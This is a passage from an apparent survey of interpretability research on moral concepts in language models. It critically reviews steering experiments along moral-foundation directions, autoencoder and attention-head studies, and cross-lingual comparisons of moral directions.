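Raimondi and colleagues then replaced the activations at a single layer of each instruct model with those of its base model. At the best layer, the gap shrank to 0.03 or less. They conclude that the bias is in a few middle-to-late layers, but the method is imprecise because it carries over everything the base model has computed up to that layer, which undoes all the earlier effects of post-training along with the bias.

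This result is compatible with the findings of Yu and colleagues, who measured whether activations distinguish kinds of text, whereas Raimondi and colleagues measured a judgment. The base models' average ratings were all between 3.5 and 5.6 for both harmful and helpful effects, so these may not have been meaningful answers to the question. Post-training could greatly change how a model answers while adding little to what it can distinguish.

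### Data, method or architecture

Text carries the culture of the people who wrote it, so structure that comes mostly from pretraining may reflect that culture, even if it looks independent of any developer's values. OLMo's pretraining text is mostly English, so the directions that formed in the first 5,000 steps came from mostly English writing. In surveys, equality and proportionality are positively correlated in the United Arab Emirates and unrelated in Belgium. Models trained only on Emirati or only on Belgian writing might differ in the same way, even though both structures would have come from pretraining.

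Varied training text can still lead to similar moral reasoning. *One Model, Many Morals* searched training data for passages related to a model's moral answers in six languages. The passages' cultural origin and training stage varied a lot with the language of the answer, but utilitarian reasoning dominated in five of the six. Because the model learned from all these passages together, this result can't show what a model trained on only one culture's writing would do.

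The differences between model families are just as hard to interpret. After post-training, separation rose in an American and a French model and fell in a Chinese one, and the effects on steering are similarly mixed. These results don't establish a cultural difference, because the models differ in pretraining text, post-training data, training method and architecture. Results also vary within the Llama family, where care separation rose by 0.35 in the smaller model but nothing changed much in the larger one.

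Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) show in *Value Drifts* how to separate some of these causes. They post-trained Llama-3 and Qwen-3 base models on the same two instruction datasets and classified the stances in the models' answers. The choice of dataset strongly affected those stances. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised it by only 1 point and instead made the answers more supportive of immigration.

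The training algorithm also mattered. Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that took opposite sides and trained the model to prefer the supportive one. On the same data, one common algorithm left support for immigration unchanged, another raised it by 15 points, and a third raised it by much more.

Even training with no obvious moral aim can weaken a value. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) added text encouraging compassion for animals to the later training of one base model, then gave the model ordinary helpfulness training. The compassion in its answers weakened, most in English, the language of the added text. Like the stances that Bhatia and colleagues measured, this result concerns answers, and activations might change less.

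To find what causes the changes in activations, researchers could post-train several base models on every combination of the same datasets and algorithms, then repeat Yu and colleagues' measurements on each resulting model. This would separate the effect of the post-training data from that of the algorithm, but not the effect of architecture from that of pretraining text, because each existing base model was pretrained on different text.

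To separate the effect of the training text from that of the architecture, researchers would have to pretrain models themselves. They could train each of two architectures on mostly English text and, separately, on an equal amount of mostly Chinese text, with three random seeds for every combination. If the moral geometry differed between the texts in both architectures, the text would be responsible. The repeated seeds would show how much the geometry varies by chance. Yu and colleagues' comparison has no such baseline, so it is hard to say whether a change of 0.25 for purity is large.

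Training these twelve models would take fairly little compute. OLMo's directions formed within 5,000 steps, or about 11 billion tokens, so the whole set would need around 130 billion tokens, about 6% of what OLMo-2 1B used in its full training. The directions might form more slowly in Chinese text, in which case each run should continue until the cosines level off.

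## What happens when the foundation directions are altered

Researchers use steering to test whether a model uses a foundation direction or merely carries it. While the model processes a prompt, they add a multiple of the direction to the activation at one layer and let the remaining layers run as usual:

$$h' = h + \alpha\hat{v}$$

In the earlier example with two numbers, the betrayal direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the sentence at (4, 4) projected to 5.6. Steering with $\alpha = 2$ moves the activation to (5.2, 5.6), which projects to 7.6. If the later layers do not use this direction, the model's answer stays the same.

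Researchers can also remove a direction or a component to test whether the model's behavior depends on it. Most work on moral foundations has only added directions.

### Questionnaire scores in 14 models

Yu and colleagues steered all 14 models along the directions they computed from vignettes, then scored the models on Atari and colleagues' 36-statement questionnaire. To allow for differences in activation size, they set $\alpha$ as a fraction $\rho$ of the average activation length at each layer. They used seven values of $\rho$ from −0.20 to +0.20.

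For each statement, Yu and colleagues calculated an expected rating from the probabilities the model gave to the ratings 1 to 5, instead of having it write out an answer. A model that puts 20% on 3, 50% on 4 and 30% on 5 scores 4.1, and steering can change this score even if 4 remains the most likely answer.

For each foundation, they fitted a straight line to the seven scores at every layer. They then chose the layer where the score rose most per unit of $\alpha$, considering only layers where the line sloped upward and fitted well ($R^2$ of at least 0.90). At least one layer met both conditions in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation.

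That count is weak evidence because some unrelated directions would probably pass as well. Almost any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range, and a direction unrelated to care would still raise the care score at about half the layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers to choose from. The test needs a baseline of random directions put through the same search, which is missing.

In the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, the slope is 1.42, so the strongest steering raises a score by about 0.28 points. By comparison, Egyptians and New Zealanders differ by 1.6 points on purity. Steering this model moved authority the least, less than a fifth as much as care, even though authority was the easiest foundation to detect across the base models.

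For each direction, Yu and colleagues report only the score for the matching foundation. A care direction that raised all five foundation scores, for example by making the model give higher numbers in general, would therefore look like a success.

*Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, by Hans Andersen and David Dichas, shows that this worry is realistic. They gave the older questionnaire to six models, and three failed two control items that 92% of the human respondents passed. One of the others, Qwen3-8B, passed with 99% probability when 1 meant "low" but only 30% when the scale was reversed, which suggests it responded more to the digits than to their meaning. When Andersen and Dichas steered with a direction from a single pair of prompts, the differences between the foundations shrank. A direction from one pair is much cruder than one from 200 vignettes,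 so this result doesn't refute Yu and colleagues, but it shows why they should report all five scores.

To check for general damage, Yu and colleagues gave 11 of the models 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Within the range of steering they used, no model lost more than 2.25 percentage points. At twice that strength, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 5.2 points. The result for the instruct version of Qwen3-30B means little because it scored 26% before any steering, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Its questionnaire scores are also doubtful, since they come from the same kind of readout. Both failures among the 70 combinations occurred in this model.

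### Opposite effects of post-training

Post-training made the Qwen models harder to steer and the smaller Llama and Mistral models easier to steer. In all four Qwen pairs, the base version responded about two to four times as strongly as the instruct version. After post-training, the slope rose from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B.

A model's confidence in its answers affects these slopes whatever its morals. Suppose steering adds $\beta t$ to the model's raw score for each rating $t$, which pushes it towards higher ratings. The expected rating $S$ then changes at the rate

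$$\frac{dS}{d\beta} = \sum_t t^2 p_t - \Big(\sum_t t\,p_t\Big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(t)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of rating $t$. For a model that spreads its probability evenly over the five ratings, the variance is 2. For one that puts 90% on 4 and 10% on 5 it is 0.09, so the same small push moves its score only about a twentieth as far. If post-training made Qwen more certain of its ratings, that alone could explain the smaller response. But it can't easily explain Llama and Mistral, unless their instruct versions are less certain than their base versions.

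The Reddit comments showed a similar split between the model families, and Yu and colleagues treat the match as confirmation. But both measurements use the same directions, so a direction that captures its foundation poorly in one version of a model would score poorly on both.

### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

A foundation direction may mix several things, so Yu and colleagues also examined the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to each direction by cosine similarity at every fourth layer. GPT-5.1 labelled each feature from the web passages that activated it most, with instructions to assign a foundation only on strong evidence. Five people who knew moral foundations theory corrected about 8% of its labels.

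According to Yu and colleagues, care in the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B divides into features for physical suffering and for emotional distress. The example of physical suffering is convincing, since one of its top passages describes maggots eating rabbits alive. But their table lists the feature they cite for emotional distress under authority, with the label "Organizational management systems, methods, and processes", so one of the two references must be wrong. In Qwen2.5-7B, the care features do include one for bullying and coercion and another for empathy and compassion.

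To steer the models, Yu and colleagues scaled the ten features' directions to the same length and added them together. Across four models and five foundations, the combined features changed the questionnaire score more than the original foundation direction did in 17 of 20 cases. In the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, they clearly changed the loyalty and authority scores, although the original directions had barely changed the authority score.

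The combined features had a larger effect, but not necessarily a more precise one. At the same strength, they lowered that model's MMLU score by up to 3.45 points, compared with 0.60 for the original direction. (The unsteered scores in the two tests also differ, at 65.2% and 62.9%, so something else may have changed.) Loyalty is the most puzzling case. The labelling found no feature that clearly represented it in any of the four models, yet ten features that nobody could confidently connect with loyalty still raised the loyalty score. Yu and colleagues blame the limited sample of web passages, but the features may also act on something broader than loyalty.

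### Schwartz values and political views

A better test uses questions from outside Moral Foundations Theory. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values describes ten values, including universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence, tradition and conformity. Yu and colleagues subtracted the average activation for authority vignettes from the average for care vignettes and steered along the resulting direction. This should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. It should also raise self-transcendence, the broader group that contains the first two values, and lower conservation, which contains the other two.

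The scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases (76%). This is better evidence than the 68 of 70 result because Yu and colleagues subtracted each model's average rating before scoring, which rules out a general preference for higher numbers as the cause.

But the 84 cases are far from independent. The two broader scores are built from the others, and because the average is subtracted, some values must fall when others rise. The six signs also tended to be nearly all right or nearly all wrong within a model. Ten models had at least five signs right, while the base version of Mistral-7B had none. If each model were a single coin toss, ten or more heads out of 14 would come up about 9% of the time.

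Counting signs also ignores how small some of the changes are. In the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, the strongest steering raised universalism by less than 0.003 points on a six-point scale, which counts as a correct prediction. The largest change in the predicted direction was a fall of about 0.24 points, for conformity in the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B.

Steering mostly failed to change the models' political self-placement as expected. The models rated their views from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), and steering towards care should have lowered the rating. It did so in only four of the 14 models. In six it moved the rating towards the conservative end, and in the remaining four, all instruct models, the slope was zero to three decimal places. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is noisy and that post-training suppresses political self-description. The second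 explanation fits the four zero slopes well, because a model that always gives the same answer will show no effect of steering. It doesn't fit the six reversals, four of which came from base models. Yu and colleagues nevertheless write in the main text that steering recovers the known link between binding foundations and conservatism.

### Spillover between foundations

If the foundations are separate inside a model, steering along one should have little effect on the others. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined this in Llama-3.1-8B in *The Straight and Narrow*. For each foundation, they subtracted the average activation for vices from the average for virtues, using English and Chinese sentence pairs written by Gemini 3 Pro. In one pair, someone at an animal shelter either volunteers to help or ignores the animals. These directions differ from those of Yu and colleagues, whose vignettes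 all describe wrongdoing.

Hu and colleagues then added each direction and used a probe to sort the resulting activations into ten classes, a virtue and a vice for each foundation. The care direction raised the probability of care-virtue by 0.113 and lowered that of care-vice by 0.118. The fairness and loyalty directions also raised the probability of authority-virtue, and all five directions lowered that of purity-vice. They conclude that fairness and loyalty are closely linked to authority, and that virtue in general requires distance from degradation.

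These shifts may say little about how the model works. If the probe reads the same layer at which the direction enters, its raw score for authority-virtue changes by

$$w \cdot (h + \lambda v) - w \cdot h = \lambda\, w \cdot v$$

where $w$ is the probe's weights for authority-virtue, $v$ is the fairness direction and $\lambda$ is the strength. The activation $h$ cancels out and no later layer is involved, so the result only restates how the direction and the probe are arranged. The ten probabilities must also sum to 1, which means that a direction that lowers the vices has to raise something else. Still, the closeness of fairness to authority agrees with the distances that Yu and colleagues found in 12 of their 14 models.

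Hu and colleagues also had the model continue short openings, and used GPT-5 to classify each continuation as virtue, vice or neither. In one opening, a teacher reminds the class of the rules. Steering towards authority-virtue led the model to write about gratitude for the teacher's guidance, while steering in the opposite direction led it to write about a student storming out. The table gives the percentage of virtuous continuations.

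| Direction | Strength −2 | Unsteered | Strength +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20 | 65 | 92 |
| Fairness | 14 | 36 | 76 |
| Loyalty | 17 | 58 | 61 |
| Authority | 17 | 55 | 87 |
| Purity | 17 | 65 | 90 |

The effects are large and appear in ordinary text as well as in ratings. The paper states that virtue exceeds 85% across foundations, but fairness reaches 76% and loyalty only 61%. GPT-5 also judged continuations only on good versus bad, not on which foundation they expressed, so a single direction for general goodness could have produced most of the results in the table.

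Another check by Hu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They inserted each direction into the model's activations and prompted it to name the moral concept. The output was "justice" for fairness, as expected, but also for authority. For purity, it was the principles of doing good and avoiding harm, and for loyalty, it was respect for autonomy.

Spillover can depend on the steering method as well as on the model. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compares methods of steering models towards Schwartz's values. Some methods shifted related values as his theory predicts, while others hit the target value about as accurately but shifted the related ones unpredictably.

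### Moral content, judgment or the word "morally"

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, November 2026) directly tests whether the parts of a model that change moral answers are specific to morality. It starts from the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong". A component that changes the answer could be responding to the moral subject matter, the request to judge someone's conduct, or the word "morally".

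To separate them, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed.

| Kind of pair | Number | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting a crying child at the playground | Mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Other norms (prudence, etiquette, aesthetics, evidence) | 107 | Saying hello to the host of a party | Keeping away from the host of a party |
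| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain | The harvest after a season of severe drought |

Each phrase appeared once before "is morally" and once before "is". The model's score was the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 disapproving ones. The gap between the two versions' scores measures the model's preference for the better one. The 14 models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, had 1 to 14 billion parameters.

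Liga and colleagues studied attention heads, the components in each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They ran the model on the worse version of a pair, replaced one head's output with its output from the better version, and measured how much the score changed. They had already used earlier moral pairs to identify the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to morality. On the new pairs, they calculated what share of all the heads' effects came from these ten. They used shares to make the comparison fair, because nearly every head in the earlier tests had a larger raw effect on moral pairs than on descriptive ones.

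The ten heads' share was no larger on moral pairs, such as comforting a child, than on pairs about other norms, such as greeting a host, whereas it would be larger if the heads were moral components. With the word "morally" in the prompt, their share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other pairs (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07), and without the word it was 0.90 times (0.84 to 0.96).

Removing the output of these heads cut the models' preference for the better version by about a fifth on moral pairs, and by slightly more on the others. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, it removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. The models thus seem to use the same heads to judge cruelty, rudeness and carelessness, and even to distinguish good luck from bad, as in winning or losing a raffle, where nobody's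 conduct is at issue.

Liga and colleagues found a matching result with steering. They computed a direction from the better and worse versions of the non-moral norm pairs, then added it while the models judged other pairs. In all 14 models, this made moral, non-moral and descriptive phrases seem better. A direction computed from the moral pairs was similar, with a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94. The virtue-minus-vice directions of Hu and colleagues probably contain much of this general approval, which would explain why they raise virtue so broadly.

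The sparse autoencoder features that Liga and colleagues first identified as moral mostly responded to the word "morally". When the prompt ended in that word, the features were 70 to 99% as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones. For example, a phrase about a good harvest activated them almost as much as one about cruelty to a child. Without the word, their activation on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33% of its former level. "Ethically" also activated them strongly, and "socially" activated them about half as much as "morally".

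This problem may be smaller for the features in Yu and colleagues' study, because they are based on vignettes that plainly describe scenes and don't end in "morally". Liga and colleagues' autoencoders also miss most of what changes between the two versions of a pair, so their result applies more to the autoencoders' features than to the models.

The models can tell the standards apart. When Liga and colleagues had them complete "is a matter of", all 14 matched the human raters' choice of standard in 81 to 92% of cases. They then removed or replaced the direction associated with moral words in the eight smallest models. In seven of them, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 2 to 11%, and the preference on other pairs fell less or not at all. The kind of standard therefore affects the judgment, but only slightly.

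These experiments used short English phrases without the usual chat format. When the models had to choose between two options, removing the ten heads had a clear effect in only about half of the models. The moral category combines harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty, so the results can't show whether a model uses different components to judge care and loyalty. But if moral and non-moral norms share most of their components, it would be surprising if each foundation had its own.

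### What a moved answer shows

The most favourable reading of the steering results is that the models have a concept of care and use it when they answer. The Schwartz scores give this some support, because they involve different questions and can't come from a preference for high numbers. In *Don't Ask* (2026), steering along a probe for a concept such as wellbeing moved models' numerical self-ratings as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept, which gives some further support for treating ratings as more than stock phrases.

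But a change of topic could have the same effect. Yu and colleagues' care direction runs from scenes of odd behaviour to scenes of cruelty. Adding it may put the model in a state like that after reading about cruelty, making statements about compassion seem more important. People might also rate compassion higher after an upsetting film, without changing their values. Yu and colleagues come close to this view in their appendix, where they write that such a direction changes how "Care-coded" the answers are.

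The questionnaire may also overlap in content with the vignettes, since both come from Moral Foundations Theory and describe the same five concerns. A direction that makes words about suffering more prominent will therefore affect the care statements most. Even Schwartz's benevolence is about helping people, which is close to the subject of the care vignettes.

Yu and colleagues could test these readings by steering along each direction and reporting all five scores, with the rating scale presented in both orders. They could use random directions and directions for non-moral topics as baselines. They could also remove the care direction and check whether the model becomes more lenient about cruelty but not about queue-jumping. Liga and colleagues' results suggest that any effect would be small.

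Steering can change not only ratings but also choices in moral dilemmas, which are less like the questionnaire. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave models dilemmas with and without an added detail, such as that the hostages are "your family". They built a direction in the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B by subtracting the activations without the detail from those with it, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the detail had made the model more likely to break a moral rule. On 32 new dilemmas, steering along this direction strengthened the detail's influence, and steering against it cancelled or reversed that influence. Steering also lowered scores on general benchmarks by 1 to 3 points. However, Sauter and Schirmer built their direction from the same kind of choices they wanted to change. The same dilemmas would be a good test of a loyalty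 direction, which ought to matter more when the hostages are relatives than when they are strangers.

Evidence that a model holds a value has to come from what it does without steering, so even a clean steering result would not provide it. The same direction can be used to raise or lower the care score, and if raising it showed that the model values care, lowering it would show that the model values indifference.

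Unsteered questionnaire answers are a poor guide to this too. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which models' descriptions of their own personality did not predict their behaviour, and neither did their stated intentions, once the context changed. The study therefore adds a separate behavioural task to its risk-taking questionnaire to test whether steering changes both together. An equivalent test for care would be to steer a model, record its questionnaire score, and then give it a task in which helping someone requires giving something up.

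## Comparing moral directions across many languages

A multilingual model processes Swahili and English with the same weights and in the same activation space. Researchers can therefore compute a moral direction from text in each language and take the cosine between the two directions, which isn't possible for directions from two different models. Directions for the same concept are usually similar across languages. How similar they are depends a lot on how much text the model learned from in each language, which makes any effect of culture hard to see.

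### One axis for right and wrong

The early work used BERT, Google's English model from 2018. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) looked inside it for a single axis running from right to wrong. Their method, MoralDirection, starts from a few dozen verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help". They put each verb into templates to form questions such as "Should I lie?", then computed a sentence embedding, a single list of numbers representing the whole sentence, for each question. They averaged the embeddings of each verb's questions to get one point $u_i$ per verb.

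Principal component analysis then finds the axis along which these points are most spread out:

$$m = \arg\max_{|w|=1} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(w \cdot (u_i - \bar{u})\big)^2$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average of the $n$ points. Unlike a difference in means, this calculation uses no labels. But Schramowski and colleagues had deliberately picked verbs that were strongly positive, strongly negative or in between, so an axis from good to bad was likely to come out first. It accounted for 26% of the variation. With randomly chosen verbs the main axis accounted for only 15%, and its scores correlated moderately or not at all with human ratings.

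To score a new phrase, they projected its embedding onto the axis and scaled the result so that "kill people" scored −1. The scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. The method takes some context into account, scoring "killing time" at 0.4. But it scores "eating meat" at −0.6, while the online respondents mostly approved of it (0.8). With only one axis, the method can't distinguish care from purity.

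### Five languages, with and without matched translations

In *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (2022), Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues applied MoralDirection to XLM-R, a model trained on web text in many languages. They machine-translated the verbs and questions from English into Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. In all five languages, the scores correlated at 0.80 or more with the original human ratings, and the scores for any two languages correlated at 0.92 or more with each other.

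That agreement was hard to interpret, because the version of XLM-R they used had learned from sentences paired with their translations. An English model supplied an embedding for each English sentence, and the multilingual model learned to produce nearly the same embedding for both the sentence and its translation. The results for lying might agree across languages because speakers of those languages judge it similarly, or because the training forced the embeddings together.

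The follow-up, *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022), separates the two possibilities fairly well. The researchers made a sentence-embedding version of XLM-R without matching translations, and did the same for five monolingual models. The table gives the correlation with human ratings in each language and the average correlation between the scores of two languages.

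| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese | Between languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five single-language models | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| XLM-R, no matched translations | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| XLM-R, matched translations | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Scores from five separate models agreed with each other about as well as scores for the five languages inside XLM-R, so putting the languages into one model did not by itself make their scores more alike. German and Chinese were closer to English in XLM-R than in the separate models, but Arabic was no closer and Czech was slightly further away. Matching translations had a much larger effect, and it brought the languages closer to each other than any of them was to the human ratings.

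Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that training on parallel translations creates an artificial similarity with English and more or less removes cultural differences. The claim about similarity is convincing, but the claim about cultural differences assumes that the other models contained them, and many of the differences they found were mistakes. XLM-R gave the German "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") a score of 0.65 and the English version −0.69, probably because the German word looks like the English "gift". It also gave "I'll strangle you!" an approving score of 0.90 in German, which a researcher who saw only the numbers might mistake for a cultural difference.

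The human ratings don't settle the matter either, because nobody collected them specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers. A high correlation for Czech means only that the Czech scores match the answers of the original survey's participants. Hämmerl and colleagues also scored the models on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and compared them with samples from four countries. None of the models reproduced any country's average pattern. But the mismatch may have little to do with culture, because the models' scores for a control item, that it is better to do good than bad, ranged from −0.55 to slightly positive.

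Parallel text may matter less when it is simply included in a model's training text. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) found it to be of limited use for this purpose, using Finnish and English. This is compatible with the XLM-R result if explicitly training a model to match translations has a stronger effect than including them in its training text.

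### Seven concepts in 16 languages

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger comparison using nine chat models from three families, all now several generations old. English made up 90% of the training text of Meta's LLaMA2, and none of the other languages in the study exceeded 0.16%. BLOOMZ, from an international research collaboration, had a more balanced mix, with 30% English, 16% Chinese, 13% French, 11% Spanish and smaller shares of other languages, down to 0.00007% for Chichewa, a language of southern Africa. Alibaba's Qwen was trained mainly on English and Chinese.

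The seven concepts were commonsense morality, deontology, utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. None is a foundation in the sense of Moral Foundations Theory. Even "fairness" here means avoiding stereotypes. For example, one pair contrasts a mother doing yardwork outside with a mother cooking in the kitchen. The study therefore can't show whether purity varies more between languages than care does. That would require separate probes for each foundation.

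For each concept, language and layer, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from paired texts, using the last token's activation. They then measured accuracy as how often the positive text in a new pair scored higher along this direction than the negative text, where guessing would give 50%. For deontology in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, accuracy was 97.5% in English, 81 to 92% in the 11 other languages in the model's training text, and 65% in Chichewa, which was not in the training text.

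They compared languages in two ways. The cosine between the directions for the same concept in languages $a$ and $b$ measures how closely they point the same way. The transfer score measures how well a borrowed direction works:

$$T_{a \to b} = \mathrm{Acc}_{a \to b} - \mathrm{Acc}_{b}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_{a \to b}$ is the accuracy of language $a$'s direction on texts in language $b$, and $\mathrm{Acc}_b$ is the accuracy of $b$'s own direction. Transfer counts as successful if $T$ is at least zero. LLaMA2's French direction for deontology gets 90.2% on French texts, so an English direction would succeed with 91% on those texts and fail with 89%. Yet 89% would still be good evidence that the two languages share something. Unlike the cosine, which is symmetric, transfer can work from English to French but not from French to English.

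The cosine similarity between different languages' moral directions peaked in the middle layers and was lower near the input and output. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, the other languages' directions were more similar to one another than to the English ones. In BLOOMZ, the directions for languages with more training text mostly resembled each other, except for Spanish. The directions for Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, the four languages with the least training text, were less similar to the rest.

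In a check on English and French, LLaMA2's directions for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.95 between the two languages. Directions for different concepts, both in English, averaged 0.56. Xu, Dong and colleagues describe the model's English directions as "relatively independent", which is too strong, because they differed only a little from those in other languages and were far closer to the French directions for the same concepts than to each other. The 0.56 is also high for concepts as different as truthfulness and toxicity, so the seven directions probably share a large component that represents general approval.

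The table shows what percentage of transfers into each language succeeded, for the eight languages in the training text of both LLaMA2 and BLOOMZ.

| Transfers into | LLaMA2 7B | Qwen 7B | BLOOMZ 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 14 | 100 |
| Chinese | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| French | 28 | 57 | 100 |
| Spanish | 28 | 0 | 71 |
| Portuguese | 14 | 71 | 57 |
| Vietnamese | 14 | 42 | 100 |
| Catalan | 57 | 71 | 42 |
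| Indonesian | 85 | 71 | 85 |

In LLaMA2, no other language's direction worked as well on English as the English one, while most directions from other languages worked on Indonesian. Xu, Dong and colleagues call this one-way transfer from languages with a lot of training text to those with little. This description fits LLaMA2 and roughly fits Qwen. BLOOMZ was trained on more English than any other language, yet every transfer into English succeeded. In BLOOMZ, one-way transfer persisted only for the languages with the very least text.

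Part of the one-way pattern comes from the scoring rule. If a language's own direction is already 97% accurate, a borrowed one can hardly beat it. In the paper's appendix data for LLaMA2, transfer succeeded in 55% of cases where the source language's accuracy was at least as high as the target's, and in 6% of the others. For BLOOMZ, the figures were 68% and 33%. Accuracy isn't the only factor, as the paper notes, but it is evidently a large one. Reporting the plain accuracy of the borrowed direction would avoid the problem.

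### Newer models

More recent studies only partly repeat the earlier work, because they changed the concept, the languages or both. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares directions for positive and negative sentiment in Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.2. In Llama-3.2, a direction computed from several languages together had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the separate English, German, Chinese and Indonesian directions, and 0.97 with the direction for Javanese, which has much less training text. Javanese also had the lowest similarity reported for Qwen-3 (0.94).

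A pooled direction is necessarily close to the directions it was built from, so these figures somewhat overstate how closely the languages match. Even so, English is not an outlier in Llama-3.2 as it was in LLaMA2. The finding also weakens the case for a universal moral direction, because if "excellent" and "terrible" lie along nearly the same axis in every language, any moral direction that partly reflects emotional tone will look universal too.

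Directions for ordinary topics give another baseline. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), directions for the same topic in different languages had cosine similarities of about 0.8 in four models, including Llama-3.1-70B. Moral directions would have to be clearly more similar than that, with comparable texts and methods, before anyone could attribute the similarity to morality.

In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from Chinese instead of English. They used the 12 values that the Chinese Communist Party promotes as its core socialist values, which include harmony, patriotism and dedication. They had a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write dilemmas based on reports in the *People's Daily*. Each dilemma has one option that upholds a value and one that sacrifices it. Graduate students filtered the dilemmas down to 14,400, which the team translated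 into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic.

Directions from the Chinese texts also steered models towards these values in the five other languages. This is some evidence against the one-way pattern, although Chinese has plenty of training text. It also bears on whether a moral steering direction from one language works in another, which Sauter and Schirmer leave open. But the rejected option in each dilemma typically favours short-term or personal gain, so the directions may represent unselfishness in general rather than anything specifically Chinese.

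Without steering, Mistral-7B endorsed the Chinese values least when the dilemmas were in Chinese, probably because it learned mostly from English and its Chinese is weak. If the language of the question brought out the culture behind it, the model should have endorsed those values most in Chinese.

### Training data or culture

The English directions stood apart in LLaMA2 but not in BLOOMZ, so a difference in how English speakers think about morality is unlikely to be the reason. The texts and translations were the same for both models. The models differed, including in the share of English in their training text, which was 90% for LLaMA2 and 30% for BLOOMZ. The four languages that stood apart in BLOOMZ were those with the least training text.

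The same pattern appears in tasks unrelated to morality. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tested models in several languages on problems with numerical answers. Activations for Chinese and Russian were close to those for English, while those for Telugu and Swahili were further away. Different cultural views of arithmetic are an unlikely explanation.

A shortage of text can also distort the cosine itself. In Llama and Qwen models, according to *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026), activations are more tightly bunched for languages with less training data. If a model barely tells a Chichewa sentence about lying from one about honesty, the resulting direction will contain a lot of noise, and noise lowers its cosine with every other direction. Suppose each estimated direction is the true one plus unrelated noise, and let $r$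 be the cosine between two estimates from separate halves of the texts. The observed cosine between languages $a$ and $b$ is then roughly

$$c_{\text{observed}} \approx c_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_a r_b}$$

With a true cosine of 0.95, $r_a = 0.98$ for English and $r_b = 0.70$ for Chichewa, the observed cosine is about 0.79. A researcher could mistake the 0.16 drop for a moral difference, but could check with little extra work by splitting each language's texts in half.

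Xu, Dong and colleagues tested whether related languages have more similar directions. They correlated the cosines for all pairs of languages with four kinds of linguistic similarity, first using all pairs at once and then taking account of how much training text the languages had. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter models and omit similarity of sounds, for which the correlations were weak or negative.

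| Similarity | LLaMA2: all pairs | LLaMA2: grouped | Qwen: all pairs | Qwen: grouped | BLOOMZ: all pairs | BLOOMZ: grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language family | −0.04 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Grammar | −0.12 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Geography | −0.25 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.31 |

Grouping the language pairs can legitimately raise the correlation from −0.04 to 0.77. In a hypothetical set of eight pairs, four include English. Three of these are pairs of related languages, with cosines of 0.70, and one is a pair of unrelated languages, with a cosine of 0.60. The four pairs without English consist of one related pair at 0.90 and three unrelated pairs at 0.80. Within each group, related pairs have cosines 0.10 higher than unrelated pairs. Across all eight pairs, however, related and unrelated pairs both average 0.75 and the correlation is zero,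 because most of the related pairs include English, which is far from the other languages.

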